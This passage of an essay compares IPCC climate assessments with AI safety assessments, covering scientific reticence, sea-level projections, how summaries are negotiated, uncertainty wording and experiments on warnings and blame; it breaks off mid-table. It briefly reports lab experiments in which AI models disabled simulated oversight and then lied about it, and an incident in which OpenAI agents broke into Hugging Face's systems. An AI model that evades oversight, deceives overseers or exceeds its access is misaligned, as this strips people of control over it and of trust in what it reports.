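The team's interviews come closer to testing reticence itself. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report." Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made later authors more cautious. These are only two men's impressions,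 and neither gave figures showing how far the reports differed from what their authors believed.

Brysse and colleagues argue that political pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the IPCC draws its authors from many countries and the pattern is older than most of the attacks. They place more weight on values that scientists absorb in training, such as objectivity, restraint and dispassion. A dramatic result provokes emotion, which scientists have learned to distrust, and it may make their peers respect them less.

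For comparison, they chose a dispute in which no industry had a stake. When some scientists proposed that a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, many geologists resisted, partly because the idea seemed too spectacular. The paleontologist Dale Russell wrote in 1982 that a colleague would typically favor the hypothesis that fitted the data and satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

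Brysse and colleagues conceded that they had examined a small share of all climate projections and that each miss could have several causes. For instance, if a process is speeding up, forecasts based on its past will lag behind it even if the forecasters are unbiased. Brysse and colleagues also said that the caution they described serves science well when no public decision depends on the answer.

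### The IPCC's sea-level ranges

The most important example in the debate is the sea-level range that the IPCC published in 2007. Ice sheets lose mass when their surfaces melt and when their glaciers flow into the sea. Scientists could calculate the melting fairly well, but their models of the flow were poor. Satellites had just shown parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models had simulated.

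According to Brysse and colleagues, the scientists who wrote the report had at least four options. They could use the flawed models with caveats, gather rough estimates from simpler methods, present their range as a probable minimum, or add up the contributions they could calculate and assume that ice flow would stay roughly constant. They chose the last option, which produced a projected sea level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. Work on rough estimates of the ice flow had begun but had not yet passed peer review.

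The table shows how the range changed. Each entry runs from the low end of the lowest-emissions scenario to the high end of the highest-emissions scenario. The figures are only roughly comparable because their starting dates differ and the 2007 range ends in the 2090s.

| IPCC report | Rise by about 2100 | Acceleration of ice-sheet flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Omits the possibility in West Antarctica |
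| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Omits it |
| 2013 | 28–98 cm | Includes it, but not a possible collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level |
| 2019 | 29–110 cm | Includes a larger Antarctic contribution |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | Includes it, and treats poorly understood collapse processes separately |

The top of the IPCC's projected range for sea-level rise fell by 29 cm in 2007, to 59 cm, and rose by 39 cm in 2013. Hansen had complained that the 2007 figures led the media to report "reduced" predictions, even though the IPCC had left out the part of the problem he considered most important. The IPCC did disclose the omission, but its caveat was harder to quote than the 59 cm figure. It said that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 cm if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that it could not exclude larger values.

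The 2007 range was therefore probably distorting. Whether it was also reticent depends on what the authors privately expected. Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said others had urged the group to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in" because the group did not know enough to give an answer. Several authors told Brysse's team that the decision was the best judgment possible at the time.

Later reports dealt with the problem differently. In its latest assessment, the IPCC plots "low-likelihood, high-impact ice-sheet processes that cannot be ruled out" as a separate dashed curve, outside the main range, so readers can see the frightening possibility without mistaking it for the forecast. On that curve, sea level rises close to 2 meters by 2100, about twice the top of the main range.

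Recent comparisons have favored the IPCC. In 1996 it projected that sea level would rise almost 8 cm over the following 30 years, and the actual rise was about 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025). But the IPCC underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated other contributions by roughly 1 cm. The same projection can therefore be used to argue that the IPCC was reticent, based on the ice sheets, or to defend it, based on the total.

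The 2013 projections have also been fairly accurate so far. Between 2007 and 2022 the sea rose by about 3.7 mm a year, slightly less than the 4 mm in the report's middle scenario. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (2026) concludes that the match gives confidence in the projections. But in *Comparing projected regional sea-level change*, an earlier conference abstract on the same comparison, Malagón-Santos, Camargo and colleagues (2025) said that the 2013 projections generally underestimated the rise. Since the same team found the projections too low and later slightly high over 15 years of data, the remaining error is too small to support a claim that they were too mild or too alarming.

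### Objections from the temperature record and failed prophecies

Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at the NASA institute where Hansen had worked, rejected the whole thesis. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, Schmidt (2019) argued that the examples from ice sheets and ozone show that scientists prefer numbers to qualitative reasoning and sometimes attach poor caveats, but that they are "weak tea" as evidence of a bias against drama.

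He pointed out that some scientists do make dramatic predictions. Two had forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and Schmidt was among their critics. In 2008, others predicted imminent global cooling. He wrote that critics objected in both cases because the claims had a weak physical basis, not because they feared drama. His group had made a dramatic prediction about Arctic ozone in 2005 that proved skillful.

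Schmidt also worried that people who favor an exciting doomsday scenario can use the idea of reticence to dismiss experts who reject that scenario, by treating their denials as further evidence of reticence. Some catastrophes can be ruled out. For example, he thought a sudden release of Arctic methane could not be large enough to seriously affect the global climate, because there isn't enough methane and nothing similar happened in earlier warm periods.

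A commenter who signed as "stefan" and wrote as a fellow climate scientist was not fully convinced. He replied that the dramatic forecasters were exceptions, that scientists who take bold positions risk ridicule and public attack, and that writing by consensus favors whatever many authors can agree on. The two men were partly arguing about different things, because Schmidt's examples show that bold scientists exist, but most scientists, or committees, could still lean toward mild projections.

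*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic check, and it covers temperature. It compared 17 projections with temperatures up to 2017. The projections came from the first three IPCC reports and from a literature search for early models that had projected both future temperatures and the greenhouse gases driving them. Schmidt co-wrote the paper.

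Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm, and three were too cool. The team then separated errors in climate physics from errors in guessing future emissions. For each projection, they divided the warming by the increase in "forcing", the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences, and multiplied this ratio by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The team found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

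The study included Hansen's own projections. The scenario he had called perhaps the most plausible in 1988 projected about 54% more warming than occurred, mainly because he had expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. After the team corrected for forcing, the scenario was consistent with observations. When the team compared temperatures directly, a scenario from his 1981 paper, which the Department of Energy had criticized, had the highest skill score of all, 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement.

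These results are strong evidence against a general bias in climate science. But they cannot show whether scientists were too cautious about ice sheets, because global temperature is among the quantities that models predict best. The test was also lenient, because a projection passed if it differed from observations by no more than the margin of error, which is wide over short periods.

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck studied a different set of forecasts, 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since 1970, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and none of those 48 had come true. Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones put it 21 years away. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for instance, had been predicting environmental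 collapse since 1970, sometimes with what he called "near certainty".

Nobody would have survived to record a correct forecast of catastrophe, so the failure of these forecasts is less informative than whether the forecasters expressed uncertainty. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for other people. Forecasts that gave no uncertainty about the date also tended to be easier to find online. The public could therefore hear exaggerated warnings about the climate even while official assessments were understating the loss of ice.

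### The limits of hindsight

Each side's evidence depends on which forecasts it selected. Suppose scientists project 20 quantities and get ten right, five much too low and five much too high. A reviewer who starts from changes that came faster than expected will find only the five low projections, and one who collects predicted disasters that didn't happen will find only the five high ones. Hausfather's team reduced this problem by setting criteria for inclusion before scoring the projections, but they covered only temperature.

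Even a fair sample could not separate reticence from honest error. To show that the authors were reticent about the 2007 sea-level range, a researcher would need their private estimates from that time. Interviews years later are a poor substitute because the authors know how people received the report and may have changed their minds about the ice.

Climate scientists have decades of satellite data on a quantity that changes a little every year, and their projections include numbers and dates. Warnings that AI could destroy humanity have no such record because, as Rode and Fischbeck (2021) write in *Apocalypse now?*, apocalyptic forecasts "have, by definition, no prior history".

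Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are easier to check than warnings about the consequences, but a correct forecast would not confirm such a warning. Fischbeck similarly argues that a sound prediction of sea-level rise does not establish that a catastrophic flood will follow, since people can adapt.

Ice sheet loss is probably the closest climate parallel to a loss of control over AI. Both involve a poorly understood process that might speed itself up and that an expert body has hesitated to quantify. The IPCC's 2007 range was misleadingly low because it left that process out, while Hansen, who tried to include it, assumed a doubling that has not yet happened. The record therefore gives no simple rule for correcting official statements about AI. Someone who assumes these statements understate the risk because the IPCC once underestimated ice loss needs a reason to prefer that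 precedent to the temperature projections, which needed no consistent correction, or to Ehrlich's forecasts, which were far too pessimistic.

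## How the wording of IPCC and AI assessments is agreed

Drafting records can show who changed a sentence and at what stage, which can't be learned from the accuracy of old forecasts. The IPCC publishes drafts and review comments, and researchers have interviewed its authors and watched its meetings. They have found that governments remove awkward material from IPCC summaries, but that much of the caution comes from the scientists themselves. Governments have far less power over the wording of the AI assessments, and nobody has studied the drafting of those assessments in comparable detail.

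### The IPCC procedure

An IPCC report takes several years to write, and governments take part from the start. They approve its outline and nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected leaders choose the writing teams from those nominees. More than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries worked on the assessment completed in 2014, according to *Summary report, 27 October* (2014) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that sends observers to UN environmental talks.

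IPCC authors send a first draft of each chapter to outside experts. They then revise it and send a second draft to experts and governments, along with an early version of the Summary for Policymakers. According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet on review, authors answer every comment on the two chapter drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who take no part in writing it. According to an IPCC (2024) description of their role, they are responsible for ensuring that the text reflects genuine controversies.

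Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary. Their delegates then meet the lead authors, usually for about a week, and go through it line by line. When delegates cannot agree on a sentence, a smaller group negotiates new wording with the authors and brings it back to the full meeting for approval.

According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet on approval, governments "accept" the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each line. After that, apart from minor editing, authors may change a chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, so negotiations over the summary can alter the chapter.

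The rules require the summary to agree with the chapters. The scientists who are lead authors judge whether it does, and they can reject any wording their chapter doesn't support. But governments work by consensus, so in practice one determined country can also hold up a sentence. If consensus proves impossible, the rules allow a government to have its differing view recorded, though cutting the sentence is often quicker.

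Both the authors and every government must therefore accept each sentence in the summary. This protects the summary against false additions much better than against omissions. A government needs support from the chapters to add a claim, but it can remove one just by continuing to object, because an omission doesn't contradict the chapters.

### Fixed phrases for uncertainty

IPCC authors express uncertainty in fixed phrases, or calibrated uncertainty language. One set of phrases gives probabilities.

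| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors sometimes add "extremely likely" for a probability of 95–100%. They rate their confidence in a finding separately, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how well different lines of evidence agree. They normally state a probability only when their confidence is high.

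Most of the ranges overlap. An event with a 99% chance is "likely" as well as "virtually certain", so an author can weaken a finding considerably without making it false. The IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections were "likely" ranges, which allowed up to a 34% chance that the true rise would fall outside them. If the full 34% were split evenly above and below the range, the chance of the sea rising above it would be about one in six.

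The IPCC's likelihood scale lets readers follow changes in its judgment. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 "very likely" (at least 90%). In 2013 it judged it "extremely likely" (at least 95%) that human influence was the main cause. By 2021 it had dropped the likelihood term and called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet.

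Terms such as "very unlikely" describe an event's probability, not its severity. A 5% chance gets the same term whether the event is a late train or the end of civilization. Later experiments found that readers also attach their own numbers to these terms.

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted the fixed phrases in the physical science volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment. They found that the average confidence level was "medium" and called the tone "remarkably conservative". In the University of Adelaide's *Study shows IPCC is underselling climate change*, Herrando-Pérez concluded that an "overstatement of uncertainty" was obscuring a climate emergency.

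The count doesn't show that the authors overstated anything. "Medium confidence" is the right phrase when authors are moderately confident in a finding, and a report that covers many unsettled questions will use it often. The IPCC's guidance also lets authors state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts, without a qualifier, so a count of qualifiers leaves out the findings they are surest of.

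### What governments take out

The best-known dispute over deletions followed an April 2014 meeting in Berlin, where governments approved the summary of the IPCC's volume on mitigation (ways to limit climate change). Robert Stavins, an economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter to the volume's leaders that delegates had cut almost 75% of his section of the summary. He wrote that they had removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable, including nearly all the explanations and examples, and that one or two countries were sometimes enough to remove a sentence.

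Governments also cut charts that showed emissions for groups of countries sorted by income. Three IPCC authors, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, criticized the decision in *Science* that July. In the same issue, three others, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, replied that no way of grouping countries is neutral. The UN climate treaty divided obligations between developed and developing nations, so a chart that put China or Brazil in a new category could look like an argument for giving it new duties.

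Most of the material cut from the summary in Berlin was about who was responsible for emissions and how countries might cooperate. Little of it was about how dangerous climate change would be, and it stayed in the full chapters. The deletions are good evidence that governments protect their interests, but weaker evidence that they play down the climate threat.

In Brussels in 2007, according to news reports, China and Saudi Arabia wanted to lower the confidence level from "very high" to "high" for a finding that climate change was already affecting many natural systems. Authors protested. The published sentence gave no confidence level, which left readers with less information than either side's version.

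*Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) uses ethnographic methods, which involve observing people at work, to study the summary of the 2014 synthesis, a short report that combined all three volumes of the assessment. De Pryck examined the procedures, graphics and rhetoric that scientists and governments used to arrive at a common text. Her subject is how participants construct a consensus, not whether the result is milder than the scientists' opinions.

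The Copenhagen meeting that approved that synthesis is an example that seems to support both the critics and the defenders of the process. Delegates could not agree on a box about what would count as "dangerous" climate change, a term in the UN treaty that has legal significance, so they dropped the box. The Associated Press reported that the word then disappeared from the summary altogether, although "risk" appeared 65 times. Yet the same delegates approved a warning of "severe, pervasive and irreversible impacts", which is stronger wording but has no legal significance.

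Delegates from 195 nations approved the next synthesis in March 2023, and observers gave differing accounts of how countries had influenced it. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* concluded from the Bulletin's account that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other big emitters or fuel producers had weakened the message. IISD, which publishes the Bulletin, wrote that no single delegation had dominated and that the issues raised reflected many concerns. Both can be right, since several countries can each weaken a summary a little. The session ended 49 hours late, which led to complaints about inclusivity.

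Individual disputes are poor evidence of the overall effect of government approval because reporters and angry authors remember the sentences that caused trouble. Katharine Mach, Patrick Freeman, Michael Mastrandrea and Christopher Field (2016) compared whole drafts in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. Summaries shrank when a topic was politically sensitive and governments failed to agree, which fits what happened to Stavins's section.

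Mach, Mastrandrea and Field also followed one summary through every stage. Most of the changes came before the approval meeting, as authors responded to written comments, and mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. Changes during the meeting focused more on policy relevance, fuller examples and nuances of expert judgment. The three had helped to run one of the IPCC's working groups, so they knew the process well but were also assessing their own work. A summary could also become milder as it grew longer, which word counts would not detect.

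### When approval sharpened the text

In November 1995, governments met in Madrid to approve a summary that included the first official finding of a human effect on climate. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the wording, and "appreciable" human influence became "discernible". Yet the most famous accusation about IPCC editing is that it made the report more alarming.

After the meeting, Ben Santer, a lead author of the chapter on the causes of warming, removed several cautious passages from it, including a statement that none of the studies cited gave clear evidence for blaming greenhouse gases. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the Wall Street Journal of corrupting peer review. Santer and his colleagues replied that they had been responding to review comments, some from governments, and that the chapter had to agree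 with the summary.

An adjective in the summary was softened during approval, and the chapter then became more assertive. The stronger chapter has held up well, since later assessments were increasingly certain that humans were the main cause of warming. But Seitz was right that the procedure allows scientists to revise a chapter after governments have settled what its summary says.

### Caution in the scientists' own drafts

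For their book *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes, Dale Jamieson and four colleagues looked for sources of caution within the teams that wrote assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and sea-level rise. Oppenheimer, Oreskes and Jamieson summarized the argument in *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, published in Scientific American. They found no fraud or deliberate deception, but they found a tendency to underestimate how severe a threat was and how fast it might develop.

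Cautious wording has been blamed partly on "univocality", the need scientists feel to speak with one voice. Some fear that officials will mistake public disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Others fear that mixed advice will make it hard for even willing officials to act. Authors therefore look for a statement they can all accept, which may be only the low end of a range. In one case, the strongest warning five authors could agree on was "at least 1%".

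An assessment can be reticent without any government intervening. For the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range, the scientists had decided how to treat the ice sheets before delegates began to debate the summary, so excluding governments from that debate would not have changed the decision.

The book is not fully independent of the earlier research on least drama, because Oreskes and Brysse worked on both. The book also reports no reason to doubt that assessments reflected the views of the expert community. If so, part of the underestimation was honest error that the experts shared, and only the part that came from hiding disagreement was reticence.

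People who think the IPCC exaggerates have criticized consensus-seeking for longer. Climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) responded to the essay in *Re-evaluating the manufacture of the climate consensus*, though she had not yet read the book. She wrote that she had "long railed against" the IPCC's search for consensus, and she found it odd to have Oreskes, whom she had regarded as its chief enforcer, as an ally. Her own concern has been that pressure to agree makes scientists sound surer than they are about how much of the warming humans have caused.

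These complaints are compatible. A committee that insists on a single agreed position may hide the views of members who fear something much worse and of members who doubt the main finding. The published text would then be too confident about its central estimate and say too little about the extremes, including the worst one.

### Who controls the AI Safety Report

When the British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, it said in a press release that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the guiding principles. The most important difference from the IPCC's rules is that those in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version".

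Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which must meet at least twice for each report. Some nominees are academics and others are officials. In 2025 Britain's nominee was a government scientific adviser and the European Union's came from its AI Office. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, but if they fail, Bengio decides, so one country cannot remove a sentence by refusing to agree to it.

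The British government still has some influence. Its AI Security Institute hosts part of the secretariat, which collates the panel's comments, coordinates edits and advises Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the 2025 edition that it was important to him that the government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". These arrangements don't show that officials softened the text, though their advice could affect it even without a veto.

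The first full edition, in January 2025, followed these rules, according to the UK government (2025). Bengio and colleagues described the advisory panel's contribution to the second, in February 2026, as technical feedback only. The 2025 list of nominating countries included the United States, whose nominee worked at the Department of Commerce, but the 2026 list does not.

The rules require the text to state where experts agree, and where and why they don't. Panel members who still object to a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, made the only dissent printed in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* of May 2024. He objected that the language might make humanity's outlook seem bleak no matter what anyone did.

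A chair can also add a statement in his own name. Writing for the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* ended on December 5, 2024, before OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3. In a note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach. He warned that such trends could have "profound implications" for AI risks, but said there was no information to confirm or rule out major new dangers. The note let him update the report within weeks, without asking 95 other experts to agree.

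### How the UN panel reaches agreement

The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have the final say on its assessments. They are 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed for three years. The founding resolution did not settle how they should work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles.

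The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a more elaborate plan, with notes of dissent and an advisory council that could change the report's language by a two-thirds vote. Under this plan, no single country would have been able to block a sentence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its first report quickly. Its members first met in March, held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published the report in July. UN agencies supplied rapporteurs, and the UN's digital technology office coordinated the secretariat, but the staff who helped draft and edit the text answered to the panel on matters of substance.

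According to the disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member of the panel need endorse every point. The panel can therefore publish a warning that a few members think goes too far, but readers cannot tell who disagreed with which sentence, or how many did.

The panel was blunt about AI agents, systems that act on their own to pursue goals. It wrote that the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly" as they gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. It also warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not say how probable such outcomes were.

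Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the UN panel's report, thought that consensus had hidden human responsibility for AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the report's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU and argues that each revision moved human designers further out of view. Salvaggio wrote that the panel had made a political choice in an apparent attempt to be neutral. Like the IPCC's Berlin dispute, his complaint is about blame rather than the size of the danger. He acknowledged that one passage attributes harm to "design and deployment decisions". Elsewhere the panel described AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable", so the report does not conceal human responsibility throughout.

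The UN report and the *International AI Safety Report* should not count as two independent opinions. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN panel had helped to write or advise on the safety report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The UN panel also cites the safety report.

### One passage in three editions

All three editions of the safety report summarize expert opinion on loss of control in a few lines, so readers can compare the wording from one edition to the next.

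| Edition | Current AI systems | Expert views on future loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Pose "no significant" risk | Implausible; likely; or low-likelihood but worth considering because it would be so severe |
| January 2025 | Lack the capabilities | Implausible; likely to occur; or modest-likelihood but worth attention because it would be so severe |
| February 2026 | Show "early signs" of relevant capabilities, but not enough for loss of control | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention because it would be so severe |

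As one would expect, the descriptions of current systems became a little more worrying as the technology improved. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, repeats the middle edition's claim of "broad consensus" that existing AI could not cause a loss of control. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues were listing laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

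The descriptions of expert opinion are harder to interpret. Between the first two editions, "low-likelihood" became "modest-likelihood", which sounds like an increase. Without a fixed scale, nobody outside the writing team can tell whether the estimate rose from 1% to 5%, rose from 5% to 20%, or stayed the same while the wording changed. By contrast, when the IPCC went from "likely" to "very likely", readers knew that the minimum probability had risen from 66% to 90%.

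The 2026 edition merged the two more worried groups into one. The phrase it uses for their view, "sufficiently likely that they merit attention", could mean a 2% chance or a 90% chance.

The full text of the same section is stronger than its summary. It reports that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others don't because they think AI may never develop the necessary abilities, or people may detect and stop dangerous behavior in time. A policymaker who read only the summary box would learn that some experts "give credence" to extinction, but would find less of the reasoning on either side.

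The Forecasting Research Institute helped produce numerical forecasts of AI capabilities for the 2026 edition, but the section on loss of control contains no probabilities. This is consistent with the interim report's position that expert opinion cannot replace research. The section lists "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence.

Comparisons between the 2026 safety report and the UN panel's work need particular care because the two define loss of control differently. The safety report defines it as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In its September brief, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems might have met the panel's definition for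 a while, but it did not meet the safety report's because people stopped the agents. An expert could therefore honestly call loss of control implausible in the safety report and say in the panel's brief that it had nearly happened.

### Bengio in his own voice

If the reports' procedures made them much milder than what Bengio, their chair, believes, his personal statements should be consistently more pessimistic than the reports, and some are. In July 2023, a few months before Britain asked him to lead the safety report, he told Australia's ABC that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. No edition of the report's summary on loss of control contains a figure like that.

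A fixed scale would not necessarily have made the official text sound more urgent. On the IPCC's scale, a 20% chance of catastrophe is "unlikely", and so is Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. A reader might well find the phrase "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" more worrying, though it is much less informative.

Bengio gives policy advice only in his own name, which is part of the difference between his personal writing and the interim report. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published on his personal website, he wrote that the interim report left such advice out "as requested".

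His signed statements inside the reports are not always more pessimistic than the surrounding text. In the foreword to the 2026 edition he called the pace of AI progress daunting, but wrote that working with the other experts had left him "hopeful". The 2025 edition carried a disclaimer that it "does not represent the views of the Chair". The 2026 disclaimer added the word "necessarily", which leaves open the possibility that Bengio agrees with the whole report.

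Bengio's darker statements of September 2026 drew on the official report of that February, which had named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system capable of it, a tendency to behave that way, and surroundings that allow it. The report covered only work published before December 2025 and concluded that AI agents could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause loss of control. The Hugging Face incident happened after Bengio signed the report. In the UN panel's press release, he applied the report's framework to the incident, saying that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

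Readers may not distinguish the chair's statements from the institution's. When the UN panel published its first report in July, its press release quoted Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The executive summary, which the panel's 40 members had approved, makes the narrower claim that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions. Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters attributed the warning about catastrophic harm to the whole panel.

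That was a reasonable reading, because the members had also written about possible catastrophic outcomes and the panel itself had issued Bengio's words. But a chair's personal remark can make an institution sound more alarmed than its agreed text. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, warned in the same press release that humanity would miss out on AI's benefits if it stayed on its present course. If Reuters had led with her remark, the panel would have seemed worried about missing those benefits instead.

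### What nobody has measured

Researchers have counted the IPCC's words, compared its drafts and watched its delegates argue, but they have not compared the published sentences with confidential estimates the authors gave before writing. There is less evidence on AI assessments, and no outside researcher has published a study based on watching either AI body at work. The rules for the safety report call for an open and publicly known process but do not require anyone to publish drafts, reviewers' comments or the writers' replies.

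The 2026 safety report had a writing team of just over 30 people, so surveying a team like it would not be difficult. Each member could anonymously write down a probability of loss of control by an agreed date, using an agreed definition, before the first draft and again after the last. The answers would show whether "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" meant something closer to 2% or to 50%. Comparing the two rounds would also show whether the writers' estimates had changed during drafting or only the wording had.

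## Experiments on warnings, uncertainty and trust

Writers who soften a warning are often guessing how readers would react to a blunter one. Researchers can test these guesses by randomly assigning people different versions of a message and comparing their reactions. Most of these experiments concern disasters, the climate or official statistics, and only a few concern AI. People fear being blamed for giving a warning, and observers do blame those who warned when nothing happens, but being open about uncertainty reduces trust less than many scientists and officials assume.

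### Fear of blame

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) used ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether fear of blame keeps people quiet. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine the virus would kill millions, but if it never emerged, the money would be wasted.

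The researchers told half the participants that the warning would carry their name, and the other half that it would be anonymous. They told both groups that decision-makers would take it seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

On these terms the warning was worth giving. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, and the vaccine would cost $100,000 for each death it averted. But 19 times out of 20 the virus would not appear and the warner would seem to have been wrong. The people who had to give their names rated their willingness to warn slightly above the middle of the scale on average, so fear of blame made them less willing to warn but did not stop most of them.

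Another study asked some participants to imagine a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others a storm with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost equal. The 539 American participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when warning about the unlikely storm (an average of 3.67, against 3.24 for the likely one). The payment was imaginary, so the difference between the averages means more than either average alone. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity for both storms.

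Caviola and colleagues also surveyed elected officials and AI researchers, whose warnings might matter. They asked 498 local officials in the United States to imagine using a newspaper article to alert the public to a possible loss of revenue. The officials were more inclined to stay anonymous if the loss was unlikely but large, though only by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Another 500 participants, all AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, considered two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for. They worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely, severe risk than of the likely, milder one (3.56 against 2.96).

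This is direct evidence that AI researchers expect the unequal blame that theory predicts. However, it measures only their worry about criticism, and researchers who worry can still speak publicly, for example by signing an open letter.

The worry that a warning will be judged by its outcome has some basis. Participants judged a decision to warn as less justified when the disaster did not happen, even though the warner had known the same things in either case. Psychologists call this outcome bias. It appeared even in a sample of judges and lawyers, whose work requires them to assess past decisions fairly.

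People were more willing to warn of a risk when they were anonymous or when there was objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see. They were also much more willing if someone else had already given a warning. In a simulation, the people who thought a risk was likely, or who cared least about their reputations, spoke first and prompted others to speak, much as in Kuran's model of revolutions.

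Readers can't judge the expertise of someone who warns anonymously. The researchers suggest publishing each warner's estimate alongside their expertise and perhaps the type of organization they work for. In a field as small as frontier AI safety, a description detailed enough to be convincing might also identify the person.

Warners can also reduce blame without anonymity by saying that a risk is unlikely but worth addressing. When nothing happened, people found warners who had said this more trustworthy and less blameworthy than warners who had given no likelihood, though some blame remained. The public is therefore more forgiving than the villagers in the parable, who call the boy an alarmist for announcing a 5% chance of a wolf.

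Research on weather warnings has found similar results. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington found that false alarms make people less likely to take precautions. PreventionWeb describes this as the first evidence that the "cry wolf effect" is one reason people don't comply with weather warnings. But Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people trusted and obeyed warnings more when the warnings included a probability.

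### Admitting uncertainty

An institution may leave uncertainty out of a statement for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether this fear is justified, four online with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In a typical version, participants read that an official report estimated unemployment in Britain at 1,484,000. Some read only this. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others also read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average effects across the four online experiments, in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

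| Compared with stating no uncertainty | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
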